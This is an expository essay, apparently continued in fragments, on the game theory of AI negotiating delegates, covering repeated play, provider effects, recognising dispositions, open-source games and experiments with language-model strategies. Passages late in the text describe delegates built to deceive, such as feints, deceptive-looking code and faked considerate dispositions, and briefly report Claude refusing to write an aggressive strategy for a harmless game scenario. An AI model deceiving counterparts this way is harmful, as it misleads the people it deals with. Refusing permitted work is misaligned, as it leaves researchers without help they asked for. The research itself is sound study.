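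In the price contest, two soft delegates raise prices from 0.667 to 0.733, and buyers pay more for fewer goods. Sklivas describes the quantity-setting firms as behaving more like perfect competitors and the price-setting firms more like colluders. A regulator concerned about buyers would want the quantity-setting firms to stay in their prisoner's dilemma, and would worry about the price-setting firms even though they have no dilemma. An agent that is considerate towards the other principals in the game may harm people outside it.

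### Delegates that meet again

Delegates that deal with each other repeatedly can respond to what happened last time. Suppose two delegates play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and after each round there is a 0.9 chance of another, so they play ten rounds on average. A considerate delegate uses tit for tat: it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's previous move. A self-serving delegate always defects.

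1. Two tit-for-tat delegates cooperate throughout, so each expects 10 × 3 = 30.
2. A delegate that always defects gets 5 from a tit-for-tat delegate in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + 9 × 1 = 14.
3. The tit-for-tat delegate in that pair gets 0 and then 1 in each later round, or 9 in total.
4. Two delegates that always defect get 10 × 1 = 10 each.

| Own expected total | Other uses tit for tat | Other always defects |
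|---|---|---|
| Own delegate uses tit for tat | R = 30 | S = 9 |
| Own delegate always defects | T = 14 | P = 10 |

Every round is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the choice between the delegates is an assurance game. Greed is −16 and fear is 1, so the critical share is 1/17, or about 6 per cent. A principal does better with the tit-for-tat delegate if more than that share of the others have one.

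To find how likely another round must be, let w be the continuation probability and use R, T, S and P for the payoffs of a single round. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w). Two tit-for-tat delegates earn R/(1 − w) each, while a delegate that always defects earns T + wP/(1 − w) from a tit-for-tat one. Tit for tat is the best reply to itself if

R/(1 − w) > T + wP/(1 − w)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and rearranging gives

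w > (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs above, the threshold is 2/4, or one half. The numerator is what a delegate gains by defecting once, and the denominator is how much more it gets by defecting against a cooperator than against another defector.

Fear doesn't change with the number of rounds. A tit-for-tat delegate that meets a constant defector loses P − S in the first round and then does as well as a defector would have. So repetition can remove the reason to exploit a considerate delegate, but it never fully removes the reason to protect oneself. A higher continuation probability makes the first-round loss smaller relative to what two considerate delegates stand to gain, so the critical share falls from 1/2 at a probability of 0.6 to 1/5 at 0.75 and 1/17 at 0.9.

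Skyrms applies the same transformation with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a continuation probability of 0.6. His considerate strategy, Trigger, never cooperates again after the other player defects. The totals are 7.5 for each of two Trigger players, 7 for a defector against Trigger, 4 for Trigger against a defector and 5 for each of two defectors. This is also an assurance game, but the critical share is 2/3, so a cautious player might well defect. Skyrms concludes that repetition turns the problem of cooperation into the problem of the stag hunt but doesn't solve it.

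#### How the result can fail

These calculations assume that nobody knows which round will be the last. Suppose the delegates play exactly ten rounds, and a provider offers a self-serving delegate that plays tit for tat for nine rounds and then defects. Against an ordinary tit-for-tat delegate, it earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, while the other earns 27. Two of these late defectors earn 28 each, and two tit-for-tat delegates earn 30 each. Greed is 2 and fear is 1, as in the single-round game, so the choice is a prisoner's dilemma again. The damage is much smaller, since each side loses only 2 points when both choose late defectors, but a delegate that defects one round earlier would do better still against a late defector.

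A delegate that always cooperates can cause trouble as well. It earns 30 with a tit-for-tat delegate, the same as another tit-for-tat delegate would, so principals would have no financial reason to avoid it and it could spread unnoticed. A delegate that always defects could then earn 50 from each unconditional cooperator it met. Bendor and Swistak (1995) note in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation* that researchers have made conflicting claims about the stability of cooperation, including the well-known claim that tit for tat is evolutionarily stable.

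Considerate delegates may also disagree about what counts as cooperating. The forum post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts* points out that repeated games usually have several good equilibria, some better for one player and some for the other. If Ana and Ben traded regularly, her delegate might regard 650 euros as the fair price and his might regard 550 as the fair price. Each could treat the other's offer as a defection and retaliate, leaving both worse off than at either price. The two-by-two table leaves this out because it assumes that any two considerate delegates will cooperate. It also assumes that a delegate told to play tit for tat does so, and only experiments can show whether language models do.

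### Delegates that tend to meet their own kind

Considerate delegates can also do well in a single round if they mostly meet each other. A marketplace might sort agents by their record, or agents might choose their own partners. In a model by Skyrms and Robin Pemantle, players became more likely to return to partners with whom they had done well, and stag hunters gradually came to meet other stag hunters.

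Go back to the single-round payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with one delegate that always cooperates and one that always defects. Suppose that with probability r a delegate meets one of its own kind for certain, and otherwise it meets one at random. If x is the share of considerate delegates, the expected payoffs are:

- considerate: 3r + (1 − r)3x
- self-serving: r + (1 − r)(1 + 4x)

The considerate payoff minus the self-serving one is 3r − 1 − (1 − r)x. This difference is positive for r above 1/3 when considerate delegates are very rare (x close to 0), and for r above 1/2 when nearly everyone has one (x close to 1).

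| r | Rare considerate delegate, against 1 for the self-serving majority | Rare self-serving delegate, against 3 for the considerate majority | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.2 | Self-serving delegates take over |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.4 | The two kinds coexist |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 | Considerate delegates take over |

At r = 0.4, considerate and self-serving delegates earn the same when a third of the delegates are considerate, and the population settles at that share. As r rises, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to something like chicken, then to one in which the considerate delegate is dominant, without ever becoming an assurance game.

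Considerate delegates can spread when rare if r is above (P − S)/(R − S), and they can resist self-serving newcomers if r is above (T − R)/(T − P). Which threshold is higher depends on the payoffs. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/3 for spreading and 1/2 for resisting newcomers. If r is 0.6, considerate delegates can persist in a population they already fill but can't spread in a self-serving one, so the result is an assurance game.

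The threshold for resisting newcomers has the same formula as the minimum continuation probability in the repeated game. In both settings, a defector among considerate delegates gets T some of the time and P the rest. It gets P in the repeated game because its victims retaliate, and under sorting because it keeps meeting other defectors.

Whether this affects a principal's decision depends on why similar delegates meet each other. If a marketplace sorts delegates by how they behave, Ana's delegate will meet worse partners once she switches to a self-serving one, and she should count that against switching. If considerate delegates meet each other only because their principals live in the same town, Ana's partners would stay the same after she switched, and she would still get 5 instead of 3. Considerate delegates might earn more on average in such a population, but no individual principal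 would have a reason to keep one.

#### Selfishness and the index of assortativity

In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) generalise this kind of result from two fixed types to a very wide range of preferences. In their model, individuals meet in pairs without knowing each other's preferences, and preferences spread if the people who hold them earn more. The index of assortativity, which corresponds to r in the example above, measures how much more likely an individual is to meet a given type if they are that type themselves.

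They find that evolution favours a mixture of selfishness and a particular kind of morality. A selfish individual chooses the action with the highest payoff given what the other person does. A fully moral one, in their sense, chooses the action that would give the highest payoff if both people took it. In the stable mixture, the weight on morality equals the index of assortativity. When that index is zero, selfishness is stable, which agrees with earlier work on random matching. When it is positive, selfishness is generally unstable as long as people's payoffs depend on what others do.

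The prisoner's dilemma thresholds change in their model because individuals can cooperate some of the time. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the stable type never cooperates if the index is 1/4 or less, and always cooperates if it is 2/3 or more. Between those values, it cooperates more often as the index rises. At an index of 1/2, for example, it cooperates two-thirds of the time.

The lower threshold is below 1/3 and the upper one is above 1/2, so adding intermediate types helps at the lower threshold and hurts at the upper one. Suppose r is 0.6, where considerate delegates beat fully self-serving ones. In a population of considerate delegates, one that cooperates 90 per cent of the time would earn about 3.01, slightly more than the 3 that the considerate delegates earn. A buyer who compared only considerate and fully self-serving delegates would miss this incentive to choose one slightly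 less considerate than the rest.

### One provider on both sides

Ana and Ben might both use agents from the same company. *Who Is Really Playing?* by Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) analyses what could happen if a few providers each guide many people who deal with each other. Its main examples are language models, but something similar already happens in online advertising, where one platform may bid for several advertisers that want the same slot.

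The model treats each provider as a player that tries to maximise its clients' total payoff. Clients follow their provider's instructions and don't know which provider guides the person they meet. If each provider serves only one side of a transaction, such as only buyers or only sellers, a game played once has the same equilibria as it would if the clients acted on their own. This changes when a provider serves both sides, because some of its clients then meet each other.

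Shaki and colleagues give an example in which one provider has 90 per cent of the clients on each side and another has the remaining 10 per cent. The payoffs are the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 with 5 subtracted from each, which doesn't affect anyone's choice. They find a single equilibrium, in which the large provider tells all its clients to cooperate and the small one tells all its clients to defect.

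Adding the 5 back makes it easier to check. Given that the small provider's clients defect, the large provider can compare three instructions:

- If all its clients cooperate, they earn 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 on average.
- If its clients cooperate on one side and defect on the other, they earn 2.3 on average.
- If all its clients defect, they earn 1.

The large provider chooses cooperation because its clients mostly meet each other, so any gain from exploitation would come largely at their own expense. The small provider's clients mostly meet the large provider's clients, so by defecting they earn an average of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, compared with 3 if they all cooperated. In the original units, the averages are −2.3 for the large provider's clients and −0.4 for the small provider's.

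Nine in ten clients therefore cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without repetition or recognition, but the larger provider's clients earn less than the smaller provider's. With these payoffs, the same pattern is an equilibrium whenever the larger provider has more than 60 per cent of the clients. Below that share, the smaller provider's clients meet each other often enough that the provider would do better to have one side cooperate.

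Size can also be an advantage. In another of the paper's examples, three people each choose one of two options, and those in the majority share a prize. A provider with more than half the clients can usually put its clients in the majority, so they do better than the smaller provider's clients. The paper also includes a game in which a medium-sized provider's clients do best.

#### Providers that compete repeatedly

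If the providers play repeatedly, many more outcomes become possible. Shaki and colleagues prove a folk theorem: if providers care enough about the future, they can come as close as they like to any achievable set of payoffs that gives each provider more than the others could hold it down to, and no provider could gain more than a negligible amount by deviating. These outcomes include cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but also many less attractive ones.

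A provider can see too many defections without knowing whose clients were responsible. In the proof, one provider at a time is therefore under review, and it occasionally makes a test move at a secret, random time. If another provider deviates at the same moment, the total change in behaviour will be larger than the reviewed provider could have caused alone. This clears the reviewed provider, and the review moves on to another. If unexplained changes occur too often without clearing the provider under review, the others punish it for a while. Cooperation between providers is therefore possible despite anonymity, but it takes a great deal of coordination that real companies may not have and that competition law might not allow.

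#### What the clients would choose

Shaki and colleagues describe their work as a forward-looking theory, not a claim about current systems. They assume that clients follow instructions, which is a strong assumption when the instruction is to cooperate, because a client of the large provider who ignored it and defected would get 4.6 instead of 2.7. They cite evidence that people often follow AI advice even against their own judgement and interests, but people may be less willing to do so when ignoring it would raise their payoff this much. A delegate that makes the move for its client removes this option.

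The model holds the providers' shares fixed, but a client can still change providers. One client's departure barely affects those shares, so anyone who moved from the large provider to the small one could also expect 4.6 instead of 2.7. These are the payoffs that a self-serving and a considerate delegate earn in the original prisoner's dilemma when 90 per cent of the others are considerate. Sharing a provider therefore gives no individual client a reason to stay, even though it gives the provider a reason to cooperate. If enough clients left, the provider's share would fall below 60 per cent, and the equilibrium in which it cooperates and its smaller rival defects would no longer hold.

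## Checking whether delegates can recognise each other's dispositions

When two delegates meet only once, a lot depends on whether each can tell what kind of delegate it faces. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the delegates had no information about each other, while in the two market contests they had full information. A real delegate will often have to guess from reviews, the provider's name or the way the other side writes.

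Use the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 again, and let the considerate delegate be conditional. It cooperates unless it identifies its counterpart as self-serving, which it does with probability q before either side moves. Conditional delegates never mistake each other for self-serving ones, so they always cooperate with each other. The self-serving delegate always defects. The payoffs for choosing a delegate are then:

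- R = 3, because two conditional delegates cooperate.
- T = 5 − 4q, because a self-serving delegate gets 1 from a conditional one that identifies it and 5 from one that doesn't.
- S = q, because the conditional delegate in that pair gets 1 if it identifies the other and 0 if it doesn't.
- P = 1, because two self-serving delegates both defect.

Greed (T − R) is 2 − 4q and fear (P − S) is 1 − q. When q is below 1/2, both are positive, so the choice is a prisoner's dilemma. When q is between 1/2 and 1, greed is negative but fear is still positive, so the choice is an assurance game. The critical share in the assurance game is (1 − q)/(3q − 1).

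| q | T | S | Delegate-choice game | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | none |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 | Prisoner's dilemma | none |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 | Assurance game | 50% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.75 | Assurance game | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | Assurance game | 6% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | The conditional delegate never does worse | 0% |

Every row uses the same underlying prisoner's dilemma. For other prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the threshold for q is (T − R)/(T − P), the same as the threshold for the continuation probability in the repeated game. The critical shares also match those in the repeated game.

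### When considerate delegates misjudge each other

A threshold of 1/2 may sound as easy to reach as tossing a coin, but a delegate that tossed a coin would also suspect half of the considerate delegates it met. Let e be the chance that a conditional delegate wrongly takes another conditional one for self-serving, and suppose the two make this mistake independently. Then

R = 3(1 − e)² + 5e(1 − e) + e² = 3 − e − e²

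The other three payoffs stay the same, since each involves a self-serving delegate. If e is 0.1, R falls to 2.89 and the threshold for q rises from 0.5 to about 0.53. At q = 0.6, the critical share rises from 50 to 58 per cent.

These mistakes lower the average payoff only a little, because the delegate that wrongly defects collects 5, which makes up for most of what its partner loses. They lower it more if the partner notices the suspicion and defects as well. R is then 1 + 2(1 − e)², or 2.62 when e is 0.1. At q = 0.6 the choice is still an assurance game, but only just, with a critical share of 95 per cent.

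For the coin-tossing delegate, e equals q, so greed is (1 − q)(2 − q). This is positive for any q below 1, so random suspicion never turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A buyer who wants to know how well a delegate recognises others therefore needs separate figures from trials against disguised self-serving delegates and trials against considerate ones.

A delegate can also avoid trusting self-serving counterparts by accepting that it will sometimes fail to recognise considerate ones. Suppose a cautious delegate defects unless its counterpart proves that it is considerate. Suppose also that considerate delegates can produce this proof only half the time, and self-serving ones never can. Then q is 1 and e is 0.5, which gives R = 2.25 and T = S = P = 1. The cautious delegate earns as much as a self-serving one against self-serving delegates and more against its own kind, so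 there is no critical share it must reach. If self-serving delegates could fake the proof one time in twenty, the critical share would still be under 5 per cent.

### Whether a selfish person would want a conscience

The idea that a visible disposition can benefit its owner predates AI delegates. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked whether a self-interested person would choose to have a conscience. Blushing when you lie is embarrassing, but being known to blush can be a great advantage where people need to trust each other. Frank's model concerns situations in which people gain by committing themselves to do something they will later not want to do. The tastes that help them do this differ greatly from the ones economists usually assume.

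Ana is in a better position than Frank's blusher because she can pick her delegate's disposition. A delegate that visibly can't bluff might get her a better deal than one that bluffs well, if Ben's delegate can detect the difference and takes it into account.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier worked out how visible a disposition has to be. He compares a "straightforward maximizer", who always takes the highest payoff, with a "constrained maximizer", who cooperates with people likely to do the same. He assumes people are translucent, meaning others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

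Let x be the share of constrained maximizers, m the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and v the chance that a straightforward maximizer manages to exploit a constrained one. Everyone gets P when neither of these things happens. Compared with P:

- a constrained maximizer gains R − P with probability xm and loses P − S with probability (1 − x)v
- a straightforward maximizer gains T − P with probability xv

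Being a constrained maximizer pays more if

m/v > (T − P)/(R − P) + (1 − x)(P − S)/(x(R − P))

Gauthier sets T to 1 and S to 0, but the condition is the same. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 2 + (1 − x)/(2x). When nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, successful cooperation has to be at least twice as likely as exploitation. The ratio has to exceed 2.5 when half the population are constrained maximizers, and 6.5 when a tenth are. The conditional delegate with q = 0.6 has m = 1 and v = 0.4, so its ratio is exactly 2.5, which matches its critical share of 50 per cent.

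One objection to Gauthier is that a disposition can be worth having without being worth acting on. Once a constrained maximizer has won the other side's trust, she would still do better by defecting, and Gauthier needs to explain why a rational person wouldn't. This is a serious problem for his attempt to ground morality in rationality, but it matters less for AI delegates. Ana picks the disposition beforehand, and the software then acts on it whether or not defecting would benefit her. The problem returns if she can override her delegate at the last moment or swap it for another.

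Another objection is that a person would do even better by seeming constrained without being constrained. Gauthier's condition allows for some exploitation through v, but it doesn't explain why v should stay small when people have so much to gain from raising it.

The comparison also leaves out other dispositions. Suppose Ana's delegate will cooperate, but only at 790 euros, and Ben's delegate can see that it will never accept less. Ben gains 10 euros if his delegate agrees and nothing if it refuses. Gauthier's constrained maximizers would refuse such unfair terms, but a principal might well prefer a delegate that took the 10 euros. A visible disposition can therefore help a hard bargainer as much as a considerate one.

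### Which dispositions survive in a population

*Evolution of Preferences* (2007), by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, allows players to have any preferences about the game's outcomes, rather than just one of two dispositions. Members of a large population meet in random pairs and act on their own preferences. Their material payoffs then determine which preferences spread. An outcome is stable, roughly, if a small group of entrants with different preferences can't earn more than the incumbents.

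They proved that when players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that the players couldn't both get more by acting alike in some other way. Suppose every delegate in a population defects and earns 1. A few entrants arrive that defect against the incumbents but cooperate with each other. They earn 1 from an incumbent, like everyone else, and 3 from a fellow entrant, so they earn more on average than the incumbents, however few they are. Economists call this a "secret handshake", after a 1990 argument by Arthur Robson.

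When players can't see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs. Suppose everyone cooperates because they like cooperating. An entrant that prefers to defect looks like the others, so they keep cooperating with it and it earns 5 instead of 3. A similar entrant can upset any outcome in which somebody would earn more by acting differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, that rules out every outcome except mutual defection.

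A pair of choices can be an equilibrium in the two-by-two table for choosing a delegate without being stable in a population. With q = 1, the table has R = 3 and T = S = P = 1. Both principals choosing self-serving delegates is an equilibrium, because Ana gains nothing by switching alone. But it isn't stable in a population, because two conditional delegates earn 3 each when they meet. At q = 0.75, however, a small group of conditional delegates does worse than the self-serving ones until it reaches a fifth of the population. A delegate with a secret handshake might succeed where they fail, but Ana can choose one only if someone sells it.

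#### A limited range of delegates

Visible dispositions can lead to an inefficient result if the range of preferences is limited. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton) discusses a model in which each player wants to maximise its own payoff plus a fixed multiple of the other's, and everyone can see the multiples. If a player who chooses action a gets a(1 + κb − a) when the other chooses b, the only evolutionarily stable multiple is κ/(2 − κ). It is positive when a higher action by one player helps the other (κ > 0) and negative when it hurts the other (κ < 0).

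Setting κ to −1 gives the quantity contest between two firms. The stable multiple is then −1/3, so a delegate would give up 1 unit of profit to reduce its rival's by more than 3. In the units used earlier, each firm earns about 84 instead of the 100 it would earn if both delegates maximised profit. As with the aggressive delegates in Fershtman and Judd's model, visible spite benefits a firm because its rival responds by selling less. A secret handshake would undermine this population, but the preferences allowed in the model don't include one.

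DiGiovanni and colleagues also note that an entrant with a secret handshake has to be more complex than a player that always does the same thing. If complexity is penalised, they argue, such entrants can't invade a population that always plays the Nash equilibrium. In the delegate example, suppose checking for the handshake lowers a delegate's payoff by 0.1 per meeting. A delegate that checks earns 0.9 from a self-serving delegate and 2.9 from its own kind, while a self-serving one earns 1 from everybody. The checking delegate therefore earns more on average only if more than 5 per cent of the other delegates also check. Even with perfect recognition, a small penalty for checking makes the choice an assurance game again.

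The penalties can have the opposite effect on players that face many different games. In simulations, when DiGiovanni and colleagues imposed a large enough penalty for each rule that applied to only one game, the population settled on players that maximised a single utility function, which gave some positive or negative weight to the other player's payoff. A general-purpose AI delegate might face similar pressures, since it's cheaper to build a single disposition for all deals than a separate strategy for each.

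### Contracts that the other side can or can't see

Economic models of delegation show a similar contrast between visible and hidden dispositions. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed that when principals' contracts with their delegates are common knowledge, every Pareto-optimal outcome can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing, and an equilibrium is subgame-perfect if it doesn't rely on empty threats.

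For Ana and Ben, selling the piano at 600 euros is Pareto-optimal, but so is selling it at 410 or 790. Visible contracts can therefore prevent a sale from falling through without making the price fair. The result shows only that suitable contracts exist, and the principals would still have to choose them.

Michael Katz reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 1991 about contracts that the other side can't see. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) describes his result as showing that a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with hidden contracts as without delegates. Ben's delegate can't respond to a contract it can't see, so Ana gains nothing by committing her delegate to anything except its best reply. A one-round prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, mutual defection, so delegates with hidden contracts will defect too.

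Koçkesen and Ok think Katz's result leaves out important cases. The other side may know that it is dealing with a delegate even if it can't see the contract, and in games where players move in turn, delegation may change which of several equilibria they reach. In their example, a proposer offers to split 6 dollars either 5–1 or 1–5, and both players get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. A responder without a delegate would accept 1 dollar, so the proposer keeps 5. But the responder could hire an agent whose contract pays only for rejecting the low offer or accepting the high one. If the proposer could see that contract, it would offer 5 dollars.

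When the contract is hidden but the hiring is visible, there are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder hires no one and gets the low offer. In the other, the responder hires an agent, most likely with the tough contract, and gets the high offer. Koçkesen and Ok find the second more plausible, as long as hiring the agent costs less than 4 dollars in total, because paying an agent to accept the low offer would be pointless. A player who sees an agent should therefore expect a tough one.

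That reasoning works less well for AI delegates. It assumes that hiring a delegate is a costly, deliberate step, but an AI delegate may cost almost nothing, and people may use one just to save time. Seeing that someone has one therefore reveals little about the instructions they gave it. Where the inference does work, it benefits principals with tough delegates, so it doesn't lead people to choose considerate ones.

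### Delegates that read each other's code

A delegate that is a computer program could show the other side its code. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) is an early formal treatment of this. Each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before choosing a move. Researchers now call this an open-source game. The programs are in a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one.

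Suppose Ana and Ben each submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, so Ana and Ben get 3 each. If Ana changes hers, the programs no longer match, so Ben's defects and Ana gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, without outside enforcement.

This program recognises every self-serving delegate, but it also rejects any considerate one whose code differs from its own by even a single character. If two providers wrote considerate delegates independently, the delegates would always defect against each other. Later theoretical work uses less brittle tests. Some programs cooperate only if they can prove certain statements about the other's code, and others cooperate with programs that are similar enough to them.

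#### Whether language models can read strategies

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested language models in this setting. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed the comments and replaced the strategies' names, and 84 per cent of the time when they also scrambled the other names in the code. A smaller model, Mistral Small, got 40 per cent right on the original code when it answered directly, but 80 per cent when it reasoned step by step.

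These scores suggest that models can tell a lot about a delegate from its code, and later models are probably better at it. But q can't be worked out from overall accuracy alone. A model could score 88 per cent by mistaking many defectors for cooperators but no cooperators for defectors, or the reverse. The strategies also came from an existing research library, so their programmers weren't trying to mislead anyone reading the code. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance, so a self-serving delegate could make itself harder to recognise by defecting at random.

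#### Programs written by three kinds of agent

In the main experiment, pairs of agents running on the model Kimi K2 went through ten stages. At each stage, both agents wrote a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Before writing its next program, each agent could study its opponent's previous program and the results so far. The programs could also read each other's current code while they played. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times.

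The agents differed only in their instructions:

- A payoff maximiser tried to get the highest score, with no other constraint.
- A cooperative payoff maximiser did the same but avoided deceiving or exploiting its opponent.
- A deceptive payoff maximiser used deception wherever it helped, including in how its code looked.

They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid. A player gains one point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two points when the opponent takes a coin of that colour. The considerate policy is to collect only coins of one's own colour.

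All three kinds of agent generally scored best against cooperative opponents. The other two kinds exploited cooperative agents, but only moderately. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency, but they didn't score much higher than their opponents. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against what their opponent had done before.

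Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate a population in which the more successful kinds of agent become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. This looks like an assurance game, because the outcome depends on where the population starts. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture, so self-serving agents can still win when everyone's code is open. The direction of change alone doesn't show whether they ended up worse off than cooperative agents would have been.

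The programs examined each other's code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of tit for tat that respond only to past moves, so their stable cooperation shouldn't be credited to code-reading. The ten rounds of play probably made recognition unnecessary, and a one-round game would test it better.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that their assumption of complete transparency may overstate what delegates would know in practice. A language model that negotiates directly is much harder to read than a short program, because nobody can yet predict its behaviour reliably from its weights. Even with a short program, Ben would need some assurance that the code Ana shows him is the code she runs.

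### Faked dispositions

If delegates benefit from looking considerate, self-serving ones have a reason to fake it. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, model a population in which the ability to deceive evolves along with preferences. More sophisticated individuals bear a larger fitness penalty but can sometimes deceive less sophisticated ones. The deceiver then sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. When deception fails, each sees the other's true preferences.

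Whether cooperation survives depends on the deviation gain and the effective cost of deception. The deviation gain is the most that someone can gain by acting differently while everyone else behaves efficiently. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is 5 − 3 = 2. The effective cost of deception is the lowest available value of k/d, where k is the cost of a level of sophistication and d is the chance that someone at that level deceives someone at the lowest level.

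Heller and Mohlin prove that mutual cooperation is stable in the prisoner's dilemma if and only if the deviation gain is no greater than the effective cost of deception. A deceiver among cooperators gets 5 when the deception works, which happens with probability d, and can cooperate and get 3 when it doesn't. After subtracting the cost of deception, k, it earns 3 + 2d − k on average, which is more than 3 only if the effective cost, k/d, is below the deviation gain of 2.

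Suppose one method of deception takes 0.9 from the deceiver's payoff and works 40 per cent of the time. Its k/d is 2.25, and a deceiver using it would earn 2.9, so cooperation is safe. If a better method takes 1.5 but works 80 per cent of the time, k/d falls to 1.875 and the deceiver earns 3.1. A single method with a low enough k/d makes cooperation unstable.

This condition is harder to meet than the threshold for q. In the recognition example, a self-serving delegate always defects, so it gets only 1 whenever the other side identifies it. If it fools a conditional delegate 40 per cent of the time, it averages 2.6, which is less than it would get by cooperating, even if the disguise itself doesn't reduce its payoff. Heller and Mohlin's deceiver knows when its disguise has failed and then cooperates, so under the same assumptions it would average 3.8. Delegates would therefore be far more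 dangerous if they could tell when the other side had seen through them.

When cooperation is stable in this model, everyone has the lowest level of sophistication. Nobody needs to be good at spotting deception, because the effort of deceiving even the most naive players outweighs the gain. If deception takes little enough effort, no stable state exists. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would then cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and periods of deception and inefficient play.

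Deception may be inexpensive for AI delegates. A person has to learn to lie well, whereas a provider can develop a deceptive delegate once and spread the cost over all its clients. But providers can also spread the cost of detection. In an extension of the model where individuals' preferences can depend on whom they face, whole populations can stay at a higher level of sophistication to make themselves harder to deceive. In the prisoner's dilemma, this works only if the sophistication reduces each individual's payoff by less than 2, the difference between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

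The main result also depends on players seeing each other's preferences perfectly whenever nobody is deceiving anyone. Heller and Mohlin find that if there is any chance that they don't, games like the prisoner's dilemma have no stable state, however costly deception is. The recognition example, where a q above 1/2 was enough to protect cooperation, makes different assumptions. It has only two kinds of delegate, and the conditional one responds directly to the other's type. In Heller and Mohlin's basic model, entrants can have any preferences about the game's outcome, and incumbents can't have preferences about whom they are playing.

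A delegate that is only slightly less considerate than the rest can gain an edge in the recognition example, as it could when delegates tended to meet their own kind. Suppose a delegate defects one time in ten, and conditional delegates identify it a tenth as often as they identify one that always defects. At q = 0.6, it earns about 3.01 from a conditional delegate, so it can spread even though a constant defector can't. At q = 0.75, it earns only about 2.97, so it can't spread either.

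## Reading the payoffs from experiments with AI delegates

The calculations for repetition, sorting and recognition assume that delegates behave exactly as designed. A language model told to be tough may still cooperate a third of the time, and one told to be considerate may keep retaliating after a misunderstanding. Researchers therefore have to measure R, T, S and P. An experiment that does so has five steps:

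1. Assign each delegate a disposition at random, and keep everything else the same, including the model and the principal's goals.
2. Have every kind of delegate play every other kind, and also its own kind.
3. Average what the principals receive in each pairing. If principals have different roles, such as buyer and seller, each role needs its own four averages.
4. Calculate greed (T − R) and fear (P − S), look at their signs, and compare R with P.
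5. Estimate how much greed and fear could have varied by chance.

It's easy to go wrong at step 3 by leaving out the deals that fell through. Suppose Ben's delegate is considerate. A self-serving delegate completes the sale of Ana's piano 60 per cent of the time, at 250 euros above her minimum. A considerate one completes it 95 per cent of the time, at 190 euros above her minimum. Among completed sales, greed seems to be +60. If failed sales count as zero, the averages are 150 and 180.50, so greed is −30.50.

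Step 5 is difficult when language models write the strategies. If 25 strategies of one kind play 25 of another, there are 625 matches but only 25 strategies on each side, and one unusually good strategy raises the average through all 25 of its matches. It is therefore better to redraw strategies than matches, at random and with replacement, and to recalculate greed and fear each time. If fear is positive in only 70 per cent of the redraws, the results are not enough to distinguish an assurance game from one in which the considerate delegate is dominant.

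### Strategies written by language models

Willis and colleagues carried out most of these steps in January 2025. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. GPT-4o then turned all the strategies into Python programs, which played each other.

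The researchers repeated this with three kinds of prompt. The Default prompt described the game and asked for a strategy. The Refine prompt also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy. The Prose prompt asked for a plan for a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, which the model then adapted to the game. An early scenario was about academics deciding whether to share their findings. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it, so the researchers switched to a commercial engineering scenario.

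The test depends on which entry in the published table is T and which is S. When GPT-4o's aggressive and cooperative Default strategies meet, the aggressive row shows 2.09 and the cooperative row shows 1.55. Willis and colleagues write that GPT-4o's aggressive strategies outscore their opponents, so each row must show the payoffs of the attitude it names, which makes T 2.09 and S 1.55.

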